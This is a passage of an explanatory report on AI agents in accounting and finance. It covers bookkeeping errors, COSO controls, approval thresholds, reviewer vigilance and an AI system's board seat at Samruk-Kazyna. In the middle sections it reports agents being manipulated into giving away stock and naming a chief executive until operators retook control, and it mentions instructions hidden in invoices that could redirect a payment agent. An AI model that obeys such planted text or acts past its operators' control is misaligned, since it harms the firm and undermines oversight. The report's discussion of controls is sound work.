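In April the retailer buys another 1,000 lamps at $37, and delivery now costs $6,000. The agent follows its own January entry, so the books still show a cost of $37 a lamp although the true cost is $43. A hotel then offers $42 each for 500 lamps. According to the books, the order would add $2,500 to profit, but it would lose $500. The original invoice is now three months old, and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

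The models in Penrose's test date from 2025, and current ones read financial documents much better but are still inconsistent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a November test on real spreadsheets and reports. One task was to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once.

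This kind of inconsistency matters more when a task is repeated. A model that gets a particular entry right 95% of the time has a 54% chance of getting it right in all twelve months of a year. The test also treated each question separately, whereas a bookkeeper has to work from the previous month's entries, including any mistakes.

### Accountants who work with AI

People who check entries as they go can stop an error before it spreads. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combines a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms to study accountants who use generative AI. AI users supported 55% more clients a week than non-users. They also moved about 8.5% of their time, or 3.4 hours in a 40-hour week, from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers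 became 12% more detailed.

Detail can matter as much as speed in management accounting. A ledger with separate lines for lamps, chairs and delivery lets a manager see that delivery costs have doubled, which a single line called "purchases" would hide.

Accountants chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been faster or better organised. The 55% difference is therefore probably larger than the gain an average accountant could expect from adopting the software.

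Experienced accountants got more out of the AI because they stepped in when it reported low confidence in an entry. This form of exception review depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is wrong. Exception review would probably have missed the lamp delivery in April, because the agent had its own January entry as a precedent and no sign of a problem. An accountant would also need to check a sample of confident entries, especially the first of each kind, because later ones copy it.

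### What strong models still miss

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

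In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. Picking out what matters is a large part of a management accountant's job. A report can correctly list forty differences between budget and actual spending and still obscure the one that should change next month's prices. The models also chose their own output over better work by people, which is another reason not to let a model approve its own accounts.

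Epoch AI's tasks were research and analysis, so the scores do not apply directly to bookkeeping. But the blogger thezvi reports something similar in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Someone who asks an agent to "reduce stock costs" may want it to buy more cheaply, hold less stock or drop the slow sellers. If the agent misreads the request, a more capable one will carry out the wrong task more thoroughly.

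### Errors that a better model would avoid, and others

Better models and tools have fixed many of the early mistakes in buying and pricing. Futurism reports that in the simulation, GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before agreeing on the order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. It also reports that the model bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. The leading models of 2026 negotiate hard and work steadily through the whole year. Anthropic's shop had far fewer loss-making weeks after it got newer models, a visible cost figure and a mandatory price check, among other changes.

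No model can allow for information it doesn't have, such as a delivery contract that nobody has entered in the system or a competitor's plan to open across the road. This gave merchants at the car-parts retailers an advantage. An agent can also misjudge information it has been given. Claudius kept its price at $3 after a customer told it about the free Coke Zero, a failure of judgement that a newer model might well avoid.

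Dishonest customers are harder to deal with because they adapt. When Anthropic's staff grew bored with asking for discounts, they tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion of a name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that the colleague had been made chief executive, and the people running the project had to retake control.

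In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal put a Claude agent in charge of a vending kiosk in its newsroom, with a second agent as chief executive and a starting balance of $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Futurism and Slashdot.

Those agents ran on models from 2025, and later ones may be harder to fool. Vending-Bench can't show whether they are, because its simulated customers and suppliers don't share tricks on Slack or spend an afternoon looking for new ones for fun. A firm that plans to let an agent negotiate with the public could first pay its employees to try to cheat the agent, let them keep some of what they win, and cap the agent's spending during the test.

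## Internal control rules: named owners, review and sign-off

A spending cap on an AI agent is one kind of internal control. Many companies base their controls on principles from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Its sponsors are five professional associations in accounting, auditing and finance, including the Institute of Management Accountants. COSO published guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026).

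### Treating an AI's output as a claim

Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* lists five authors: three academics, one person from the audit firm EY and one from Meta. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) applies the 17 principles of COSO's 2013 internal control framework to AI that drafts text, makes forecasts or carries out transactions.

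The guidance is voluntary. Deloitte advises companies to treat it as building on the 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook". But companies use that framework more than any other to evaluate their controls over financial reporting, so auditors will probably draw on the guidance when they ask how a client checks its AI.

Ordinary accounting software gives the same result for the same invoice every time, so a firm can test it once and then control who changes it. A language model may code the same invoice differently on two days, and its vendor may update it without the firm noticing. The model's answers can also be wrong but confidently worded. Emett and colleagues therefore want firms to treat each output as a claim that needs evidence. If a model reports that delivery costs rose by 12% in March, someone should trace the figure to the invoices before a manager raises prices because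 of it.

Sometimes the best control is to use a simpler tool. A spreadsheet formula that multiplies 40 hours by $25 gives $1,000 every time, and using a language model for that calculation can only add risk.

Each AI tool should also have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. Naming an owner settles in writing who answers for an agent's error, a question that divided the finance leaders in Avalara's survey. The authority is just as important, because a controller who answers for a pricing agent but has to ask the sales department to change its settings cannot prevent it from setting another bad price.

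### Forecasts, sign-off and recorded dissent

Emett and colleagues sort the uses of AI into eight types and suggest controls for each. The type closest to management accounting covers judgements, forecasts and analysis. Its first controls are a qualified reviewer for every output that matters and written thresholds for who must sign off which decisions. The guidance doesn't specify amounts for these thresholds. The furniture retailer might let a category manager approve orders of up to $5,000 and send larger ones to the finance director. The manager could then approve an order for 120 garden chairs at $40 each, which comes to $4,800.

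The reviewer should be able to see the forecast's sources, the version of the model and its known limitations. In one of COSO's examples, a finance team's AI used payment terms from an old contract to forecast cash flow. If a customer who buys $50,000 of goods a month now pays after 60 days instead of 30, a forecast based on the old terms will overstate the cash in the bank by about $50,000. The team fixed the problem by making every forecast take its payment terms from an up-to-date store of contracts, which is more dependable than relying on a reviewer to remember the new terms.

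When reviewers disagree with a forecast, the firm should record their dissent and later compare the forecast with actual results. If the model expects the retailer to sell 120 chairs and the manager expects 100, the retailer records both numbers and the manager's reason. After a few seasons, it will know whose dissent is worth listening to, and it needs the same records to judge overrides. Writing a decision memo for every important forecast, accepted or not, also makes it harder to avoid blame by quietly accepting the model's number.

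One measure that Emett and colleagues suggest for the comparison is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

MAPE = (1/n) × Σ |Aᵢ − Fᵢ| / Aᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the forecast for product i, Aᵢ is the actual demand for it, and n is the number of products. MAPE ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low, which can matter a great deal. If customers want 100 chairs, forecasts of 120 and 80 are both wrong by 20%, but 20 leftover chairs cost the retailer $300, while 20 missed sales cost it $600. A firm should therefore also measure its forecast errors in dollars.

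The guidance also gives the example of a rule to retrain a sales model, or return to an earlier version, if its error exceeds a set tolerance for two periods in a row. This works for lamps, because the retailer can check their sales every week. For chairs that it orders once a year, the rule would not take effect until the model had exceeded the tolerance for two summers. For the packing machine, a check against actual results comes too late to help, so the reviewer has to test the assumptions before anyone signs.

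Another suggested measure is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off. It can reach 100% even if no one reads the forecasts.

### Matching payments, and what a reviewer actually checks

COSO's reconciliation example shows how exception review might work for an agent. Reconciliation means matching two sets of records, such as supplier invoices and bank payments. The agent records a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no company policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to make a decision. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person, a record of the change, and a check of sample entries afterwards.

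Suppose the agent handles 10,000 items a month. At a 95% confidence threshold, it records 9,000 of them automatically and sends 1,000 to staff. Tests show that 0.2% of the automatic entries are wrong, which is 18 errors a month. Lowering the threshold to 90% would let the agent record another 600 items, and if 3% of those are wrong, errors would double to 36. An employee with a long queue would welcome 600 fewer items and might never see the extra errors, which is a good reason for a second person to approve the change.

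The threshold also needs testing because a model's stated confidence of 95% doesn't mean it is right 95% of the time. An agent that copies its own earlier mistake can still report high confidence.

Emett and colleagues distinguish between relying on an AI's output and only using it. A company relies on the output if it is part of the evidence that a financial control works. In their example, an AI matches journal entries (the individual records in a company's books) to supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output. The company does not rely on the AI if the person responsible repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the result.

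A manager can sign off after opening the invoices or after only reading the AI's summary that "all 400 entries matched", so a signature alone doesn't show that anyone checked the entries. Companies that rely on the AI's output should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how they chose their samples, and show how they resolved exceptions. Companies can keep fewer records if someone repeats the work.

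If 1% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 60 has only a 45% chance of including at least one error. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

Some mistakes will not turn up in any sample of entries. In another COSO example, an AI used past invoices to estimate costs that had not yet been billed, so that each month's accounts would include them. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI stopped recording the cost in the months between bills. If the supplier charged $3,000 a month for cleaning, the books would show nothing for January and February and $9,000 for March. A reviewer who checked every entry would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was a missing entry. The accounting team noticed only when it analysed unexpected differences in the month-end totals. Management accountants routinely compare budgets with actual spending, and an AI that checks individual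 entries doesn't replace that work.

### What American executives certify

US law requires some internal controls at companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and the CFO to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and fairly presents the company's finances.

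They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them within the previous 90 days. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by employees with a significant role in those controls. The report must also mention significant changes to the controls since the evaluation. Replacing an accountant's reconciliation with an agent's could be such a change, and so might a vendor's update to the model, but the officers can consider the update only if somebody tells them about it.

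Section 404 of the act requires management to accept responsibility in the annual report for the controls over financial reporting, and to assess whether they were effective at the end of the year. The company's outside auditor must then give its own opinion on that assessment, although smaller companies and many recently listed ones are exempt from this step.

Neither section makes an exception for figures that software produced. An officer who did not know about an agent's mistake may still have certified the accounts truthfully, because the statement about accuracy is limited to what the officer knew. But the officer has accepted responsibility for the controls that should have caught the mistake. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, section 304 requires the chief executive and the CFO to repay bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares that they received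 in the 12 months after the company first published those accounts. Directors have separate duties.

### Which cost figures the law reaches

These duties cover far less of management accounting than they might appear to. The SEC's definition of internal control over financial reporting, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), concerns the reliability of financial reporting and the preparation of statements "for external purposes". According to the legal website FindLaw, the controls must also cover records of a company's transactions and assets. An internal cost figure falls under the definition when it feeds into the external statements.

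The lamp delivery that an agent recorded as an office expense shows the difference. At the end of January, the retailer had 600 lamps in stock, which its books valued at $37 each instead of $40. If the retailer were a listed company and its quarter had ended that day, it would have understated both its stock and its profit by $1,800. That amount wouldn't matter to investors, but the same mistake across 2,000 products would total $3.6 million.

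Now suppose the cost is correct and a model recommends selling the lamp for $60, although just as many customers would have paid $70. The retailer earns $10 less per lamp than it could have, but no control over financial reporting has failed, because the accounts accurately record sales at $60.

A forecast can be an internal matter or subject to the law, depending on how it is used. The retailer's forecast for deciding how many chairs to order is internal. If 20 chairs are unsold at the end of the year, the retailer also has to estimate what they will sell for, because American accounting rules generally don't allow a company to value stock above what it expects to receive for it. Writing the chairs down from $40 to $25 each lowers reported profit by $300, so this second forecast is subject to the law. Zillow used expected house prices for both purposes in 2021, first to set its offers and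 then to write down the value of the houses it had bought.

Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) places an agent under the controls over financial reporting if it carries out or supports a control, produces information that a control depends on, or starts, authorises or records a transaction. The same applies if the agent changes relevant reference data or can affect a significant item in the accounts. These controls would usually not apply to an agent that drafts a pricing report for a manager, but would cover an agent that places the resulting order.

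The quality of most pricing and stock decisions therefore depends on a firm's voluntary controls. COSO's framework is useful here because it also covers operations.

### Where finance chiefs want a person to approve

Finance chiefs tend to limit AI agents' authority to change the books or move money. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, CFO of the software company Aptitude, says, "It's still my name on the financial statements." He wants a person to approve AI-prepared journal entries before he would consider giving AI more autonomy. He also wants to be able to trace each entry to its underlying transaction and accounting rule, and to reverse it if it is wrong.

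Irina Berkon, CFO of the blockchain company Metallicus, would let an AI system prepare or request a payment but not approve and send the money. A person or several independent parties would have to approve large or unusual payments. Most other CFOs seem similarly cautious. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications*, no CFO was ready to give AI agents both full access to company data and permission to carry out transactions, and only 8.3% would allow even moderate autonomy.

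The old principle of separation of duties also applies to AI agents. An employee who can add a supplier, approve its invoices and release payments can invent a supplier and pay themselves. An agent with all three permissions creates the same risk, since a fraudster might manipulate it through instructions hidden in an invoice. PYMNTS reports that CFOs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to an exact amount, recipient and account. If a manager approves a $4,000 payment to a chair supplier and the agent then changes the account number, the payment fails.

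The people who set up an agent should not approve its results. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told CFO Upside that companies should separate those jobs, and Emett and colleagues recommend the same. In pricing, for example, the person who can lower a model's minimum price would not also approve sales below the old minimum.

Small teams will struggle to separate so many tasks. Garner Health, a company approaching 750 employees, has four people in accounting and three in financial planning. Its CFO, Jake Shuster, said that Claude generates nearly everything from bank reconciliations to revised forecasts. Such a company could have a second agent check the first, but Berkon warns that agents with the same permissions or vulnerabilities don't necessarily provide independent oversight. Anthropic's experience with an AI shopkeeper and its lenient AI chief executive supports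 this. If two models each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they have the same weaknesses, the share could be close to 10%.

### Reviewers who stop looking

Approval rules depend on reviewers paying attention. According to Cyprus Mail, the market research firm IDC argues that review can give companies a false sense of security when employees must judge large numbers of machine decisions. IDC's surveys found that 24% of organisations already use AI agents in finance. Depending on the task, 70% to 74% of finance respondents either review only exceptions or keep people involved in most decisions.

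According to IDC, employees who face too much complicated information get tired, decide late and miss warnings. IDC also says that when a system works well for months, employees become less alert and start approving decisions without really checking them. Giving them fewer cases helps with overload, but it may do little to keep them alert if they have not seen a genuine error for months.

Psychologists and engineers have studied this second problem for decades, particularly in aviation, under the name "automation complacency". American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University: "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks." David Wood, who co-wrote COSO's guidance, made much the same point in Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, saying that people given a routine task "just click and click and click and click and don't think".

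Reviewers may also skip corrections because they take time. Enrico Palmerino, founder of the automated bookkeeping company Botkeeper, told Accounting Today that correcting an AI can take five to 15 minutes, so users often let a mistake go. Software that learns from its users can then keep repeating the mistake. Armanino's cash-flow tool, for example, treats an entry that the reviewer leaves unchanged as correct and assigns higher confidence to similar entries. When a hurried reviewer leaves an error in place, exception review becomes less likely to catch similar errors later.

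Checking AI output takes a lot of time, even when people do it badly. Permenter and Bindels (2026), in *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, draw on an IDC survey of 2,275 finance leaders. *The emerging economics of AI in finance*, which presents IDC's research, reports that one in five finance leaders spends at least 30 hours a week verifying AI output. Thirty hours is most of a working week, so some respondents may have counted their whole team's time. Sage, the accounting-software company that sponsored the research, also has an interest in showing that output from generic AI models takes a long time to check.

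IDC expects companies to move gradually from checking individual transactions to monitoring, with employees designing and improving the process. For companies that keep reviewing transactions, it recommends grouping related alerts, saving prominent warnings for real exceptions, and showing the AI's answer next to the original document, which would make it much easier for a manager to open the invoice instead of trusting the summary. This advice is plausible but untested, as Cyprus Mail reports no measurements of how many errors reviewers miss or how many more they would catch with these changes.

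### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule captures the disagreement between the finance chiefs and IDC. Reviewing a decision pays if:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the probability that the decision is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong decision takes effect, d is the detection rate (the share of errors the reviewer catches) and c is the cost of the review.

In this invented example, an agent drafts 1,000 purchase orders a month for the retailer. Each order has a 2% chance of containing an error, and each error costs $500. Reviewing an order takes an employee six minutes, which costs $5 at $50 an hour.

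| Situation | Chance of error | Loss per error | Detection rate | Loss avoided per order | Gain after $5 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer | 2% | $500 | 80% | $8 | $3 |
| Tired reviewer | 2% | $500 | 40% | $4 | −$1 |
| Better model, alert reviewer | 0.5% | $500 | 80% | $2 | −$3 |
| Better model, tired reviewer, large order | 0.5% | $20,000 | 40% | $40 | $35 |

An alert reviewer saves the retailer $3,000 a month. If the same reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the reviews cost $1,000 more than they save, even though the agent has not changed. The reviews break even at a detection rate of 50%, which is c divided by p × L.

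A better model weakens the case for reviewing ordinary orders because it makes fewer errors, and a reviewer who rarely sees an error is more likely to miss one. But a large order is still worth checking even if the reviewer catches fewer than half the errors. This supports both the finance chiefs who insist on approval for large payments and IDC's position on the thousands of small ones.

The loss L is small when the firm would soon notice and correct the error anyway, as with a wrong lamp price. For the packing machine, L could be most of the purchase price.

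Reviewers can also do harm by changing correct orders, as many managers at the car-parts retailers did. If they change 1% of the correct orders, and each of these mistakes costs $100 on average, the cost per review rises by about $1. The break-even detection rate then rises from 50% to about 60%.

The rule has a flaw when reviewers approve orders with little scrutiny. A 30-second approval costs about $0.42 and avoids $1 of loss if it catches 10% of errors, so it is technically worthwhile. Yet the retailer still bears $9,000 of the $10,000 in expected monthly losses. Managers who believe that reviewers catch 80% of errors will expect losses of $2,000, and might therefore give the agent bigger orders.

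Exception review can produce a larger net gain than checking every order. Of the 1,000 orders, 20 are wrong. Suppose the system flags 100 orders, including 10 of the 20 wrong ones. An alert reviewer who checks only those 100 catches eight errors and saves $4,000 for $500 of work. The net gain is $3,500, compared with $3,000 for reviewing every order, but the ten unflagged errors go through. The retailer should still check a random sample of unflagged orders, because otherwise it would not notice if the system began to miss more errors.

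Botkeeper went through all these stages. Its staff first reviewed every AI recommendation, then only transactions with less than 99% confidence. Eventually the company stopped reviewing individual entries and relied on limits built into the software. Palmerino told Accounting Today that the models had become accurate enough and that careless users could make them worse. This could well have been sensible by the rule above, but he gave no error rates that would let an outsider check.

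### Finding out whether reviewers catch errors

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that it happens. Medius, which sells software for paying invoices, reports in its *Financial Census 2026* (2026) that 90% of the finance organisations it surveyed required human approval for AI decisions, yet 45% said their teams often acted on AI recommendations without human intervention. Another 46% had approval thresholds that people understood but nobody had formally written down. The respondents may have had different decisions in mind when they answered the two questions about approval, but many of these firms could not prove to an auditor that they follow their own rule.

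There is little direct evidence on how well the recommended controls work. Emett and colleagues illustrate theirs with examples that name no company and give no error rates from before and after the controls were introduced. The finance chiefs describe what they require, or would require, but don't measure the results. There are strong reasons to expect separating duties to help prevent fraud, and a named owner gives employees someone to call, but none of these sources reports a trial comparing firms that follow the advice with similar firms that don't.

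Experiments on reviewers are more informative, but their results are mixed. Participants in the Wharton study rejected only about a fifth of the AI's wrong answers. At a detection rate of 20%, the retailer would avoid $2 of loss for every $5 it spent reviewing ordinary orders. The loan officers in Tian Lu's field experiment made better decisions when encouraged to question the AI, so a firm can apparently improve the detection rate by changing what it asks reviewers to do.

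Deloitte recommends tracking how often people override AI. Its *AI Workforce Transformation* warns that falling override rates can weaken control even while the model performs steadily, leaving oversight merely "ceremonial". But the rate also falls when a model improves.

A firm can plant errors to tell whether overrides are falling because the model has improved or because reviewers have become less careful. Airport security does something similar when its software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag. Suppose the retailer adds 50 faulty orders to the queue over several months, cancels any approved ones before they reach a supplier, and finds that reviewers caught 40. The detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is well above the break-even rate of 50%. Ten planted errors would be too few, because catching six would be consistent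 with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. If overrides then fall while reviewers keep catching the planted errors, the model has probably improved. If reviewers start missing the planted errors too, the retailer should give them fewer orders to check or stop paying for the review.

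## Directors' duties, automated-decision law and a model with a board vote

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system, SKAI, to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, which holds about $96 billion of state assets. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. A large company's board usually makes the final decisions on budgets, borrowing and major investments, so a model with a vote takes part in making them.

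### What SKAI votes on

SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and has access to the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (Marabai, 2025) reports that its vote covers strategic, financial and governance decisions. In the fund's 2025 annual report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists the year's main business, which includes the 2026 budget, a plan for 2026–2030, bond issues, executives' performance targets, and buying and selling stakes in other companies. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings between its election and the end of the year, though the report does not break down SKAI's votes.

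At its first meeting, in October, SKAI mainly reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund also said that SKAI could make decisions on each agenda item and that its analysis reduced "the influence of the human factor".

In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI gives an opinion on every item and then votes, and that it had voted in favour of practically all of them, like the other directors (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). Its vote has therefore probably changed very little so far. The board has eight members, including SKAI, and decides by simple majority. If all eight vote and a tie defeats a proposal, SKAI can change the result only when the other seven split four to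 three in favour.

Near-unanimous approval is also poor evidence of good judgement. The proposals may all have been sound, or SKAI may have learned from 17 years of the board's decisions that boards approve most of what management brings them. To tell the two apart, the fund could give SKAI old proposals that later failed, with the outcomes removed, and count how many it would reject.

### Who answers for the vote

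In its announcements, the fund does not name anyone responsible for SKAI's vote. When QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, questioned the appointment, the fund replied that the law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board, which does not establish who is responsible for how SKAI votes.

Kazakh company law allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. In a law firm's analysis, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025) finds no exception to this rule in the special law on the fund. Directors also may not delegate their work, yet somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and perhaps sign its ballot. The ballots are a practical problem because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting.

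The financial regulator took the same view of the law. TASS reported in January 2026 that the regulator, in a reply that QAMS published, said the natural-person rule binds every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and personal responsibility. According to Profit.kz, QAMS also asked the Prosecutor General for an opinion and warned that courts could annul decisions in which SKAI had voted.

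That risk may be smaller than it sounds. Ospanov explains that only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against it, can challenge a board decision in court. The fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI, and the directors have rarely disagreed. Ospanov still advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation if a court annuls a decision.

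The fund kept SKAI on its board but became less definite about SKAI's status. It had told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, in its 2025 sustainability report, lists four independent directors, all human, and SKAI only as a member. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) nevertheless includes SKAI in a board of "eight people". The fund's web page, also titled *Board of Directors*, still listed SKAI in late August 2026.

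Meanwhile the fund has been extending AI to more of its work. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of up to 70% of decisions taken with AI support within two years, though "AI support" could mean anything from a summary to a recommendation. Samruk-Kazyna's *AI Trends and Opportunities for Business Process Transformation* (2026) reports that the fund held a strategy session in July 2026 whose topics included human oversight and the limits of AI autonomy.

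On 11 November anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap". Qazinform's *Kazakhstan Temir Zholy gets new chairman* (2026) reports that a court authorised his arrest on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The reports do not connect the suspected offence with SKAI. On 1 December the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek to succeed him. The same day, according to Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026), President Tokayev criticised ineffective boards and conflicts of interest in purchasing, and ordered a package of reforms within a month. Kemelova does not mention any decision about SKAI's seat.

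### An observer without a vote

International Holding Company (IHC), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, avoided the legal problem by giving its AI system no vote. In 2024 it created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a product of the technology company G42. Aiden processes the board's discussion in real time, identifies themes and offers analysis and recommendations, according to Ospanov. The directors remain responsible for their decisions.

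Aiden, as an observer, could still have more influence than SKAI has with its single vote, because a persuasive recommendation can sway every director. Directors who follow it without checking are showing automation bias, but the minutes will record an ordinary human decision. A board with an AI observer should therefore record what the system recommended and why the directors agreed, and could ask them to write down their own views before they hear the recommendation.

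### Why a model cannot owe a director's duties

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. A court can order a director who breaks these duties to pay damages and, in some countries, ban them from running companies, but neither penalty would affect a model, because it has no money or career.

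Section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. British law lets one company be a director of another, as long as the board has at least one human director. That exception does not cover a model, which lacks a company's legal personality, assets and human management.

Kazakhstan's own government has used this argument against AI officials. In *We are accountable, they are not*, Kupbayeva quotes Rostislav Konyashkin, the first vice minister for AI, who ruled out digital vice ministers for now because they could not bear responsibility for their decisions. He added that the state might consider transferring some decisions to a model that was right 95% to 97% of the time. Accuracy is a good reason to let a model decide more, but someone must still be responsible for the 3% to 5% of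 decisions it gets wrong.

### When Delaware protects directors who rely on others

Most boards will receive forecasts from a model that has no seat on the board. If a forecast is wrong, shareholders may sue the directors on the company's behalf. Delaware's courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in what they honestly believed were the company's interests. A court that applies the rule does not assess whether the decision was good. To overcome the presumption, shareholders must show something like a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in how the board informed itself.

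Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. It extends to good-faith reliance on any other person the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

The section does not mention software, and lawyers could argue over whether a model's recommendation qualifies in three ways.

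A model's forecast might count as one of the company's records, since Delaware lets companies keep their records in databases. But a forecast is closer to an opinion than to a record of what happened, such as a sales ledger. If saving an opinion in a company file made it a record, directors could rely on any adviser's opinion, and the statute's requirement to choose advisers with care would serve no purpose.

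The company that sells the model might count as the expert. Directors would have the strongest case for this when the vendor prepares a forecast for the board and takes responsibility for it, much as a valuation firm does. Their case would be weaker if the licence disclaimed all responsibility for the results. Treating the model itself as the "other person" is harder still to justify, because software has no legal personality.

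Directors are safest when they rely on a report from an officer. If the CFO tests the forecast, explains its weaknesses and recommends the investment, the directors are relying on the CFO, even though the CFO used a model. If they know that the CFO only forwarded the model's number, their claim to have relied in good faith is less convincing. The CFO also takes on a risk, because section 141(e) protects directors but not officers.

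It would be odd if the law pushed boards towards a consultant whose forecasts were worse than the model's. A consultant, however, has a reputation at stake, and directors can ask how sure he or she is. They can ask a language model too, but its stated confidence may be no more reliable than its forecast. The dispute matters less than it seems, because directors who lose section 141(e) protection still have the business judgment rule.

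### A factory that should not have been built

Suppose the furniture retailer is a Delaware company and its board is considering a $20 million factory to make its own chairs. A model forecasts net cash receipts of $6 million a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, those receipts are worth $22.7 million today, so the net present value is $2.7 million and the board approves the factory. Demand then turns out weaker than forecast, and the factory brings in only $4.5 million a year, which makes the net present value −$2.9 million.

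The loss does not show that the directors broke a duty. A court would look at what they knew and asked before the vote.

| | Facts that help the directors | Facts that help the shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the forecast | The CFO tested the model on past sales and presented a written report | A manager read a number off a screen |
| Room for error | The board learned that the project breaks even at $5.3 million a year, 12% below the forecast | Nobody asked how wrong the forecast could be |
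| The model's record | Its earlier forecasts missed by 6% on average | They missed by 25%, and the directors had the figures |
| Warnings | The board discussed a large customer's plan to leave and still saw a good case | The sales director's email about that customer went unanswered |
| Personal interests | None | A director owned the land and did not tell the others |

The 12% is probably the most useful number for the directors. A model that usually misses by 25% cannot support an investment that fails when the forecast is 12% too high. Directors can see this without understanding machine learning, but they need to ask for the break-even figure and the model's record, and compare them.

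In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at $55 a share after only a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation, without a valuation study. The court held that section 141(e) did not protect them because they had no real report to rely on. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court said that shareholders can defeat a claim of reliance on an expert by showing, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the advice, or that they ignored an issue so obvious that no expert's opinion could excuse it. The unanswered email might be such an issue.

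A wrong forecast alone may not make directors liable. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors were liable for failing to foresee its losses on risky mortgages, although the shareholders pointed to public warnings. The court did not want judges to second-guess business risks in hindsight.

Since 1986 Delaware has let companies adopt a clause that frees directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, even through gross negligence, and most large companies have done so. The clause does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, so the director who concealed ownership of the land is at much greater risk of personal liability than colleagues who failed to question the model. Usually the company, and therefore its shareholders, bears the loss. Other laws can still apply to the same model. Zillow's investors, for example, sued over what the company had told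 them about its pricing.

The directors' work continues after the vote. If construction takes two years and orders fall in the first, the board can stop before it has spent the whole $20 million. Suppose it has spent $8 million, none of it recoverable, and now expects $4.5 million a year. Finishing costs another $12 million for receipts worth $17.1 million, so the board should finish the project, even though it would not have started it on that forecast. The board needs a new forecast to know this, and should ask for one when it approves the project.

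### Whether the law requires a human decision

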